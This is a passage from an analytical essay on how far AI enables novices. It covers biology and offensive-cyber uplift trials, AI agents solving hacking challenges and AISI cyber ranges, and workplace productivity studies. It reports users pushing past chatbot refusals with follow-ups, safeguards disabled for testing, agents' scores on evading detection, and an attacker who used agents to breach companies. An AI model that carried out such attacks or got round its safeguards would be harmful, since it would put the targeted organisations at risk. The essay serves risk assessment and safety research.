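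On a rough calculation, the bad advice could have hidden a substantial effect of AI. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right ones and the right method, and 41% of them had succeeded, 25 people would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. That is about a third of the AI group, compared with 18% of the group without AI. But only about 14 people with AI produced the virus, so perfect advice on DNA could have raised the number who completed the core sequence from four to at most 14, unless it also left people more time to work on the virus. Fourteen out of 77 is 18%, nearly three times the rate without AI. The bad advice could also have hidden very little, if the people who went wrong would have failed later anyway.

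The first reading is right that a large effect on the average novice was unlikely in 2025. It is a poor guide to current models, because the trial's most informative failure was in planning, where AI has improved quickly. But the second reading is still a prediction, because correct advice from a model in a test does not show that a novice would ask for it, recognise it and carry it out.

Searches in late 2026 found no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. One reason is that such trials are slow. According to METR, Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR proposes running one about every six months to check whether the faster benchmarks are still a good guide. A trial costs about as much as developing a major biology benchmark, and adding another model costs little once the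 participants are recruited, so METR thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run these trials.

A repeat of the trial would be easier to interpret than the first, because researchers now know roughly how novices do without AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat found a fivefold uplift, with about a third of novices completing the core sequence. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A twofold rather than fivefold increase makes sense if most people who gain the skill would never use it to cause harm, and those who tried would still need materials, a laboratory and a way to avoid attention.

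## Trials in offensive cyber security, with chatbots and with agents

A practice cyber attack takes place entirely on computers, so an AI system can either advise the person attempting it or carry it out itself. RAND tested both approaches on the same challenges. People with chatbots mostly failed at the harder ones, but a few months later AI agents completed all of them with almost no help.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial with human participants, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of questions that leads through a simulated attack from start to end. Half of them had AI tools, which were 2025 chatbots including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1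 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

As in biology, studies label participants' skill levels differently. RAND compared novices with "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cyber security. In its cyber tests, AISI uses "technical non-expert" for a novice with some technical expertise but limited knowledge of cyber security, such as a data analyst.

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five points among technical participants. The gains in completion were generally not statistically significant. If half of the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and the 95% margin of error on the 18-point gain would be roughly 17 to 22 points. The 13-point difference between the two groups' gains is even less certain, with a margin of about 25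 to 30 points, so Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence that novices gain more "limited".

We also can't tell from an 18-point gain whether the chain was infeasible for novices before, since that depends on their unaided completion rate. Technical participants may have gained little because most of them could finish without AI.

The chatbots' safeguards reduced the uplift by an unknown amount. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups.

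### Getting started and carrying on

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, in which performance improves across all the tasks.

Onboarding uplift and execution uplift can produce the same completion rate. In the illustrative table below, 40% of people without AI pass the first question, and 70% of those who remain pass each later one. Onboarding uplift raises only the first rate, to 60%. Execution uplift raises every rate by about a twelfth, to 43% for the first question and 76% for each later one.

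| People still in the chain, out of 100 | Without AI | With onboarding uplift | With execution uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| After question 1 | 40 | 60 | 43 |
| After question 2 | 28 | 42 | 33 |
| After question 3 | 20 | 29 | 25 |
| After question 4 | 14 | 21 | 19 |
| After question 5 | 10 | 14 | 14 |

The difference between onboarding and execution uplift matters more for longer attacks. With ten questions, 1.6% of people would finish without AI, 2.4% with onboarding uplift and 3.6% with execution uplift. Onboarding uplift multiplies the completion rate by 1.5 however long the chain is, while the effect of execution uplift compounds with each question. Neither helps much if a later step stops nearly everyone, which may be what happened in RAND's harder chains.

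Researchers can look for execution uplift by comparing pass rates among people who reached the same question. But the groups being compared are no longer random, because people who passed the first question only with AI's help are probably less skilled than those who would have passed it anyway. They lower the AI group's later pass rates, which can hide real help with execution.

If AI only encourages people who would have succeeded with a serious attempt, it hasn't enabled them. A trial could separate the effects of encouragement and instruction by giving some of the people without AI a coach who only encourages them. The distinction matters less for forecasting attacks, because someone who carries on instead of giving up is an additional attacker whether encouragement or instruction kept them going. RAND advises companies to prepare for attackers who persist for longer.

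### Comparing only the people who finished

Novices who completed a challenge with AI did so 2.2 times faster than novices who completed one without it. For technical participants, the speedup was 1.4 times. Neither result is statistically significant, and Aguirre and colleagues say only that the results may point to a larger benefit for novices.

These figures also leave out everyone who failed, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but AI can change who fails, so the people who finish with AI may be quite different from those who finish without it. In both of the following imaginary trials, ten of 100 novices finish without AI, after six hours each. With AI, those ten still finish, and so do another 18.

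| | Time with AI for the ten who would finish anyway | Time for the 18 others | Average time with AI | Apparent speed-up | True speed-up for the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 6 hours | 2 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.75 times | None |
| Trial B | 3 hours | 7.5 hours | 5.9 hours | Almost none | 2 times |

In trial A, AI doesn't speed up anyone who could already do the task. The average time falls because the newly enabled people finish quickly, perhaps by copying an answer that the chatbot got right. In trial B, AI halves the time that capable people need, but the newly enabled people are slow, and their times hide the improvement in the average. RAND's figure of 2.2 could therefore overestimate or underestimate the speed-up for novices who could already do the work.

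Counting how many people have finished by each hour, out of everyone in the group, keeps those who failed in the analysis. It also shows how many successes to expect by a given time. After two hours in trial A, 18 people with AI have finished and nobody without it has.

Something like trial B may have happened at NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking competition in which teams with AI agents under human oversight competed against teams without AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports results for 120 AI teams and 958 human teams. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the human teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI teams were slightly slower on average, but at the top of the rankings they were several times faster.

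A plausible explanation is that AI let weaker teams slowly solve challenges that they would otherwise not have solved at all. The AI teams' advantage in solve rate was also largest among lower-ranked teams. It was 3.2-fold across all participants but 1.69-fold among the top 5%. But teams chose their own category, so those with AI may have been more skilled or committed to begin with.

### The same challenges, without the novices

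After the trial, RAND gave the same challenges to AI agents. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, used Claude Code, an Anthropic product that can write and run programs. It ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that nearly everyone in the trial had failed to solve in the eight hours they had. Solving all the challenges cost under $20 in total.

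The researchers gave simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of cyber security, and otherwise stepped in only when a process stopped responding. They conclude that users without any expertise can now solve all these challenges in less than an hour, provided they can install Claude Code.

But no novice took part in the follow-up. RAND's researchers operated the agents, so the conclusion about novices is an inference. It assumes that a novice could choose a suitable agent, install it, state the goal clearly and notice when it is stuck. The researchers kept their prompts simple, but they still had an advantage at each step because they had designed the challenges and knew that a solution existed. One agent also used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so its result may overstate how quickly and cheaply it would have finished from the beginning.

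The inference is still fairly strong for the challenges themselves. RAND had already found that people without AI almost never completed the harder ones, and establishing a low unaided success rate is often the difficult part of showing enablement. Suppose an agent finishes a challenge nine times out of ten once someone has set it going properly. The challenge would stay infeasible at the 5% level only if fewer than about 6% of novices could install a commercial product, describe the goal and restart the agent when it stopped. A share that low seems unlikely among people who are comfortable with computers.

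A small trial could check this. If researchers gave agents to 20 novices and only five completed one of the harder challenges, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would run from about 9% to 49%, entirely above the 5% level. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned novices to work with or without a 2026 agent. The nearest is *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), which studies how agents affect beginners' engagement, strategy, confidence and learning, but performance is not its main outcome.

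Sperisen and colleagues go further and say it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if not now. But a practice challenge gives the user a target, a clear goal and an unmistakable sign of success, and nobody tries to stop them, whereas a real attacker has to find a target and avoid detection and arrest. The researchers accept that future assessments need defenders who respond to an attack. Still, these obstacles don't seem to stop everyone. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that an apparently low-skilled attacker used agents to breach at least 14 companies.

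### What the user can ask for

A person with a chatbot still has to do the work. At each step, the advice must be right and the person must understand it and carry it out. Suppose an attack has ten steps, the chatbot's advice is right 95% of the time, and a novice carries out correct advice successfully 80% of the time. The chance of completing all ten steps is

(0.95 × 0.8)^10 ≈ 6%

If an equally capable agent does the work itself, the novice's 80% no longer applies at every step, and the agent completes the task with a probability of 0.95^10, or about 60%. If only half of novices manage to start the agent, a novice's overall chance of success is about 30%. An AI system can therefore enable many more people without becoming more knowledgeable, because it leaves less of the work to them.

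This is delegation, so a trial with an agent needs to test what a novice can ask for and whether they can recognise a wrong or incomplete result. Chatbot trials instead test what a novice can learn and apply before the deadline.

Delegation also makes people's results more alike. When novices use chatbots, their results depend on their own talent, patience and reading speed, so a better chatbot tends to raise their success rate gradually. Novices who delegate to the same agent share its strengths and weaknesses. If it can't get past one step, nearly all of them fail, and when a new version can, the task may become feasible for nearly all of them at once.

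*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 24-hour hacking competition with university students and 17 new challenges, in which 41 of the 95 contestants used an AI assistant. The team analysed 2,299 messages. Many contestants had said they would work cooperatively with the assistant, but under time pressure they increasingly chose to hand it whole tasks.

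Often this did not work well, because novices wrote vague prompts or repeated the same question hoping for a better answer. Tang and colleagues concluded that the limiting factor was often the contestants' prompts rather than the model's reasoning. Contestants with little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI experience achieved competitive scores, while some with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. A few beginners used the assistant to learn missing concepts quickly and solved challenges that, in the researchers' judgement, they could not otherwise have approached. The study had no randomly assigned group without AI, so it can't show how many beginners the assistant helped in this way.

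Tang and colleagues also ran agents alone on the same challenges, in 12 combinations of software and model. The best scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost about $96. This supports RAND's inference, since an agent that plans its own work depends less on the user's prompts. But results varied sharply with the agent's design, and a novice might not pick the best combination.

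Some skill therefore remains useful, although it is increasingly skill with AI rather than hacking. Anthropic has found a similar change among people who misuse its models. The techniques these people use are becoming a poorer guide to the danger they pose. A more durable sign is whether they have built software that lets a model link the stages of an attack with little human input.

People who delegate a task may also finish it without getting better at it. CyLab Security Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026), a post by an online education platform, reports that students who returned to its competitions after AI tools became widespread improved at nearly half the rate of earlier returning students, while new entrants arrived better prepared than any group in six years. The platform has an interest in promoting its teaching, and other things changed over those years. But misuse does not require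 lasting skill. A person who can get an agent to carry out an attack adds to the number of possible attackers for as long as they have the agent, even if they understand nothing about the attack.

### Agents alone on simulated networks

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, to test how much agents can do without a user. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success on The Last Ones, the 32-step practice attack in Anterola and colleagues' list. AISI estimates that the attack would take humans 20 hours. Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Opus 4.6, which easily solved the challenges in RAND's follow-up, never completed this longer attack.

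Results improved within weeks. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice as many as the earlier version. It had also completed the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, one more than Anterola and colleagues list. Neither range had active defenders, and the models started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

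AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. It expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In results published in December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that it was able to finish, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's results are strong evidence that it is reliable on this range, since a model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed in all 12 attempts less than 5% of the time.

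The agents received a goal and no further guidance. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and few people would find either price prohibitive.

Several features of the test made success easier than it would be in a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and it had automated protection but no security team to respond. For these reasons, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The agency's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, still thought it possible, and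 "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

The lack of a security team may be the most important difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, found that the model scored 100% on individual tasks in simulated network attacks but only 52% on tasks in evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Evading detection, the skill that matters most against an alert defender, had therefore barely improved between the two models, while success on an undefended range had risen from zero to 100% of completed attempts.

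These results still do not measure uplift, because AISI did not test how much the models would help a human attacker. A beginner could hardly complete any of these ranges unaided, so a beginner's result with an agent would depend mainly on whether they could obtain one that would do the work. RAND's follow-up used publicly available models on easier tasks, while the Zero Energy models lacked the safeguards of the public versions. Restrictions on access may therefore now prevent more novices from carrying out the harder attacks than lack of skill does. Those restrictions may not last long, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the best models, and expects some with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

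## New tasks in ordinary work, and whether the skill stays

Studies of ordinary work can answer two questions that trials of dangerous skills mostly leave open: whether a task people newly do with AI was infeasible for them before or just not worth the time, and whether they can still do it once the AI is gone. Employers can study both on harmless tasks, with hundreds of their own staff.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

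In May 2026, METR described three measures of how much more productive AI makes a person. Their results differ because people who get an AI system change which tasks they do, as well as doing their old tasks faster.

Uplift on old tasks is the time a person's pre-AI tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks the person chooses once AI is available. Uplift in value compares what a day's work is worth with and without AI, even if the tasks differ.

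METR's example is a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. She still spends half the day on each kind of work, so she now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

uplift on old tasks = (4 × 1 + 4 × 1) / (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) = 8 / 6 ≈ 1.33

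uplift on new tasks = (4 × 1 + 8 × 1) / (4 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) = 12 / 8 = 1.5

The gain is therefore 33% on the old tasks and 50% on the new ones. The gain in value is between the two, depending on how well extra pull requests can substitute for documents. In METR's example, the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, so it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41%.

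The order of the three measures follows from the options the engineer turned down. With AI, she could have kept her old mix and done a third more of everything, which would have been worth 5.33. She chose the new mix, worth 5.66, so the gain in value can't be smaller than the gain on old tasks. Without AI, she could have done the new mix on a smaller scale. The full amount would have taken 12 hours, so in eight hours she would have finished two thirds of it, worth about 3.77. She chose the old mix, worth 4. Her old day was therefore worth at least two thirds of her new one, so the new day is worth at most 1.5 times the old one.

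The three measures differ more when AI helps much more with one task than with another. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

| | Gain on old tasks | Gain in value | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests become twice as fast | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| Pull requests become five times as fast | 67% | 124% | 200% |

The ranking assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and that people know where AI helps them. If the engineer wrongly believes that AI speeds up her documents, she might write six documents and four pull requests in her eight hours. The uplift on these new tasks is 25% and the value of her day rises by 22%, both less than the 33% uplift on her old tasks. Such mistakes are realistic, since people in a METR trial in early 2025 overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average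 of 40 percentage points.

### Cadillac tasks

The engineer wrote pull requests before she had AI. People take on other tasks only because AI has made them easy. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call these "Cadillac tasks" in *Formal Uplift*, the mathematical companion to METR's note. One of the two researchers began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Each app would have taken him months before and now takes minutes, but they argue that it would be a mistake to conclude that his productivity soared. He had done almost no personal programming before, which suggests that he never thought the apps were worth much compared with the effort.

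Time saved can exaggerate the value of such tasks without limit. Suppose an academic spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work and four hours on a website that would have taken her 120 hours without AI. The whole week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, so she appears to be 3.9 times as productive. But her choices imply only that she valued the website at more than four hours of her usual work and less than 120. If an hour of her usual work always has the same value, the week's output is worth between 1 and 3.9 times what it would have been without AI.

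Cunningham and Whitfill's formulas use the time each task takes without AI, so if the clerk would never have finished his file converter without it, his uplift on new tasks is undefined. His uplift on old tasks leaves the converter out, because it wasn't part of his work before. His uplift in value can still be defined, since it depends only on what his work is worth with and without AI.

A task of low value to the user can still do serious harm to others. Suppose a man could have set up a fraud with three months' work but never thought it worth the trouble, and AI reduces the work to an afternoon. The fraud is a Cadillac task for him. He could have done it before, so he isn't an enabled user, but he is still an additional fraudster. Forecasts of misuse therefore need to include people who could have caused harm but didn't bother, as well as people who couldn't.

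METR found signs of a gap between speed and value when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected a larger gap. The figures are self-reported, and METR recruited the sample largely through professional contacts and public directories. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating the gain.

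Estimates from chat records can also count uplift on new tasks as uplift on old ones. Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that the Claude chatbot raises overall productivity by about 17%. They found that Claude cut the time for the requests people brought to it by 80%, then applied that saving to whole categories of work that made up about 11% of all tasks, weighted by pay. METR objects that people probably choose the tasks within each category that suit Claude best. For example, Claude may help someone translate a paragraph five times faster without speeding up the rest of a translator's job.

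### Asking workers what is new

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, who estimated that, on average, 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise. This figure may overstate enablement, because the question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* was whether "no one would have done it if Claude hadn't", and a respondent could truthfully say yes about work she was able to do herself.

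OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports something closer to enablement. In its survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, 75% said they could now complete tasks they "previously could not perform", such as automating spreadsheets or developing technical tools. The table shows how four imaginary tasks would count in each of the two results, if respondents answer accurately.

| Task done with AI | Nobody would have done it otherwise (Anthropic) | The worker could not do it before (OpenAI) |
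|---|---|---|
| A programmer finishes a scheduled job in half the time | No | No |
| A programmer builds a chart display she never had time for | Yes | No |
| A clerk writes a converter that the IT department would otherwise have written | No | Yes |
| A clerk writes a converter that nobody else would have written | Yes | Yes |

Only the last two rows are enablement. Anthropic's question leaves out one of them and includes the programmer's chart display, which isn't enablement. Much of the new work Anthropic describes resembles the chart display. Staff mentioned interactive dashboards, documentation, additional tests and exploratory work that wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. In a separate analysis of usage records, 8.6% of tasks were fixes for small annoyances that people would normally put off.

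In a few of the interviews, AI seems to have let people do work they otherwise could not have done. An engineer who normally works on backend code built a complex user interface with Claude and said, "I would not have been able to do it, definitely not on time." Because he added "definitely not on time," it is unclear whether he lacked the skill or the weeks needed to acquire it. Another employee said that Claude helps them persist with tasks they would have given up on immediately. AI can make a task feasible for such a person without teaching them anything, because they now finish it before they lose patience.

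The 27% figure is imprecise. Respondents chose from bands 20 percentage points wide, starting at 0–20%. If Anthropic used the middle of each band to calculate the average, the average would have been 10% even if no respondent had done any new work. The survey wasn't anonymous, and enthusiastic users of Claude were probably more likely to answer it.

OpenAI's 75% is a share of workers and Anthropic's 27% is a share of work, so the two can't be compared. A worker needs only one new task to count towards the 75%. If three quarters of workers each did one new task in every hundred, new tasks would make up less than 1% of all tasks. Nobody checked whether respondents would have failed without AI, or whether they completed the tasks well. Some may have wrongly assumed that they couldn't do something they had never tried. OpenAI also found that coding-related messages from staff outside engineering,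 IT and research had risen by an average of 36% in six months. This confirms that more people are attempting technical work, but not that they succeed. Both companies also have a commercial interest in these findings.

An employer could test these reports by asking a random sample of staff to attempt their next "new" task without AI, with the usual deadline and their usual access to colleagues. The share who succeed would show how many of the tasks were feasible without AI.

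### Consultants who had never programmed

In spring 2024, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran a trial that did not rely on workers' own judgement. It gave consultants data science tasks outside their normal skills. Half could use ChatGPT with GPT-4, while the others were trained to use search engines and programming websites. Each person did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024) compares the results with those of 44 BCG data scientists who worked without AI.

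AI made the largest difference when consultants had to write code to clean and combine two sets of sales data. Those with AI reached 86% of the data scientists' average score, 49 percentage points more than those without it. Even consultants who had never written code reached 84% with AI, compared with 29% without it. On a statistics task, AI narrowed the gap with the data scientists from 32 percentage points to 12. AI also helped on a football prediction task, but consultants who used it remained well behind the data scientists.

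The average score on the coding task was high, but few people got everything right. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, the academic paper on the trial, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues scored the task by the share of ten necessary steps that a person took correctly. Only five of the 167 people who submitted work with AI produced a fully correct answer, and none of the 133 without AI did. If AI had made no difference, all five would still have been in the AI group about one time in 20. AI enabled most consultants to get through much of the task, but it may have enabled only about 3% to complete it perfectly. Which figure matters depends on whether someone else can fix a nearly correct answer.

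More people with AI than without it submitted the coding task, so comparing only the submissions leaves out some people without AI who gave up. Wiles and colleagues report that their main results remain statistically significant after accounting for dropouts.

The consultants already cleaned data regularly with other software, so they knew what a correct result should look like, which Sack and colleagues consider critical. Consultants with moderate coding experience also did 10 to 20 percentage points better with AI than self-described novices, even on tasks that involved no coding. The researchers suggest that programming teaches people to break a problem into parts they can check separately.

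The researchers designed the tasks so that GPT-4 could not solve them alone. Current agents can do far more of this work themselves, so the trial is a better guide to how people use an unreliable assistant than to what a consultant could get done today.

### Workers further from the field

In a trial at a British company, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025, *The GenAI Wall Effect*) looked for the point at which AI can no longer meaningfully narrow the gap between specialists and outsiders. As Fortune (2026) describes the design, the specialists were web analysts who regularly write articles for the company's website. The outsiders were marketing staff, who do related work, and data scientists and software developers, who do not. Everyone outlined an article and then wrote it, some with the company's own AI tools and some without.

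According to Business Report's *The ‘AI wall’ is real, and it’s limiting what workers can do*, marketers, who work in a related occupation, nearly matched the specialists at developing ideas when they used AI. Expertise still mattered in writing the article, where AI narrowed the gap less than it did for the outline, and people furthest from the field gained little.

The trial was small, with 78 participants according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI helps employees learn faster but hits an ‘expertise wall’*. If they were evenly divided by occupation and access to AI, each group had 13 people, so only large differences could be distinguished from chance. The position of the wall also depends on the AI tools available at the time. If a model could write a publishable article alone, a software developer would have little to do except recognise that the article was good enough.

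Both trials suggest that AI helps most when users already understand what a good result looks like. Consultants who couldn't program still knew what clean sales data looked like, but a software developer may find it harder to tell whether an article would appeal to the company's customers.

### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a much larger set of records, about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated both the user's expertise at the task and the outcome.

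| User's rated expertise | Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

The comparison is between sessions of the same kind, in the same month and with tasks of similar value. Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the problem seems to help nearly as much as mastery. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else.

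Expertise here means understanding the problem, not knowing how to program. In one of Anthropic's examples, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because he knows exactly which rules the program must enforce and notices when it breaks one. The clerk who knows his customer records well might therefore rank above a programmer who has never seen them. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded with firm evidence 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Not understanding the problem seems to reduce success much more than not being a programmer does.

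But every session in the data used Claude, so there is no group without AI, and the success rates don't measure uplift. Experts can get better results with a tool even when it helps novices more. For example, if novices would succeed 1% of the time without AI and experts 30%, then rates of 15% and 33% with AI would mean a gain of 14 percentage points for novices and only three for experts.

The ratings may also exaggerate the gap. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could have made its user look less expert. Novices may also be less likely to run the tests that provide firm evidence of success. Experts were about twice as likely as novices to achieve success backed by firm evidence, but only about 1.2 times as likely to achieve at least partial success.

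### Learned and borrowed ability

These results all describe what people can do while they have AI. A person has learned an ability if they can still do the task without the AI, and has borrowed it if they can't. In the illustrative table below, the first two people look the same until they lose the AI. The third had the skill before using AI and has since lost some of it.

| Chance of success | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
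|---|---|---|---|
| Learned ability | 2% | 60% | 50% |
| Borrowed ability | 2% | 60% | 2% |
| Existing skill that fades | 60% | 90% | 40% |

The BCG consultants' ability mostly depended on having ChatGPT. At the end of the trial, everyone answered technical questions without it, and Wiles and colleagues found that people who had used it for the tasks did no better than the others. Sack and colleagues add that people who had done the coding task scored the same on these questions as people who hadn't. They compare AI to an exoskeleton, a frame that supports a person's movements only while they wear it.

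This was a weak test of whether people can learn from AI, though. Participants had 90 minutes for each task, were working to a deadline and didn't know a test would follow. They were then tested on technical knowledge instead of being given a second dataset to clean. Someone who used AI for programming every day for a year might remember much more.

The consultants' aim was to finish a task, and people who set out to learn may use AI differently. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) ran a randomised trial in which participants studied a technical field by themselves, with either a large language model or traditional resources. They examined how the effects differed between users. Such a trial can distinguish using a chatbot as a tutor from using it to produce answers, provided that it also tests people without the chatbot. Sack and colleagues cite other research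 in which AI was an effective personal tutor when people used it specifically to learn.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI and human skills, draws the same distinction under the heading "Assisted performance is not retained competence". People's own impressions of their skills are a poor substitute for a test. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, those who delegated most felt their skills were growing in value, but they may have been thinking of their skill at directing AI, which they could not use without it.

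Losing an old skill is different from failing to learn a new one. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling, describes a study of colonoscopies in which continued exposure to AI assistance substantially reduced doctors' ability to do the task. Some staff in Anthropic's study also worried about losing skills, while others thought they were learning faster or could recover the skills if needed.

Fading skill can also make AI look more useful than it is. In the last row of the table, AI raises the person's chance of success from 60% to 90%, an uplift of 30 percentage points. A year later, after the person's skill has faded, the uplift is 50 points, even though the person does no better with AI than before. A trial that takes AI away from habitual users therefore measures how much they now depend on it, which may be more than it originally added.

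### When the difference matters for misuse

Borrowed ability, which lasts only while the user has the AI's help, is enough for a harmful act unless the user loses access before finishing. Safeguards that a company adds later can remove borrowed ability but not learned ability. Suppose an AI system enables 1,000 people to do something dangerous, and 200 of them learn to do it without the AI. If the company then withdraws the system or blocks all their accounts, only those 200 can still do it.

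Long projects are more exposed to such a loss, just as they are to discovery. Someone who has learned the skill could carry on alone.

Withdrawing one system doesn't help much if the user can switch to another, and a company can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The user also keeps whatever they have already made. The clerk's converter will keep working after his subscription ends, although he won't be able to repair it if the format of the records changes. Similarly, someone who has used AI to write malicious software can keep using it after losing access to the AI, but won't be able to repair it if a change in its targets stops it from working.

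Ability borrowed from an AI is also less reliable because the user may not notice the AI's mistakes. In the BCG trial, people who had used ChatGPT were worse than the others at judging which problems it could solve, and Wiles and colleagues describe them as overconfident. Anthropic describes a related "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude requires the coding skills that heavy use of Claude may erode.

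Unnoticed mistakes can greatly reduce a user's chance of completing a task with several steps. Suppose a task has five steps and the AI gets each one right 80% of the time. A user who can't recognise a mistake has a 0.8^5, or about 33%, chance of completing the task. A user who catches and corrects three quarters of the mistakes has a 95% chance of getting each step right and about a 77% chance of completing the task.

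Even a beginner can notice some mistakes, such as a program that crashes, but a mistake in a laboratory may show no sign for weeks. AI assistance should therefore help beginners more with cyber attacks than with biology, at least while the AI still makes frequent mistakes.

More accurate AI would reduce the advantage of people who understand the task. If the AI in the example were right 98% of the time at each step, the user who can't spot mistakes would succeed about 90% of the time, and the more knowledgeable user about 98% of the time. The gap would shrink from 44 percentage points to about seven. Anthropic suggests watching its own records for this change, because a falling return to expertise would mean that models were starting to supply the judgement that users now bring.

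## Finding newly enabled users in usage records and incidents

Unlike trials, in which researchers select the tasks and participants, AI companies' usage records show what people choose to do with AI. Investigators also occasionally recover an attacker's whole exchange with a model. These records have no comparison group, though, so anyone searching them for newly enabled users has to judge what each person could have done without AI.

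The largest published attempt to do this covers ordinary use. For the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations with its Claude chatbot from one week in November 2025. A Claude model read each conversation and answered questions about it, including whether the user could have done the task alone. The table shows the results for the whole sample and for two types of request.

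| The model's estimates | All conversations | Software development | Personal life management |
|---|---|---|---|
| User could have done the task alone | 88% | 82% | 96% |
| Average time without AI | 3.1 hours | 3.3 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Average time with AI | 15 minutes | 16 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Task succeeded | 67% | 61% | 78% |

On these estimates, Claude at best speeds up the user's work in most conversations, but 12% of conversations in the sample, or about 120,000, involve a task the user couldn't have done alone. Software development makes up 15% of all conversations but 22% of those 120,000.

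The 12% includes failed conversations, which don't enable anyone. If the overall success rate of 67% applied to these tasks too, about 8% of conversations would have succeeded at tasks the user couldn't have done alone. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic found lower success rates on harder tasks, including those that users could not easily complete by themselves.

### What a transcript leaves out

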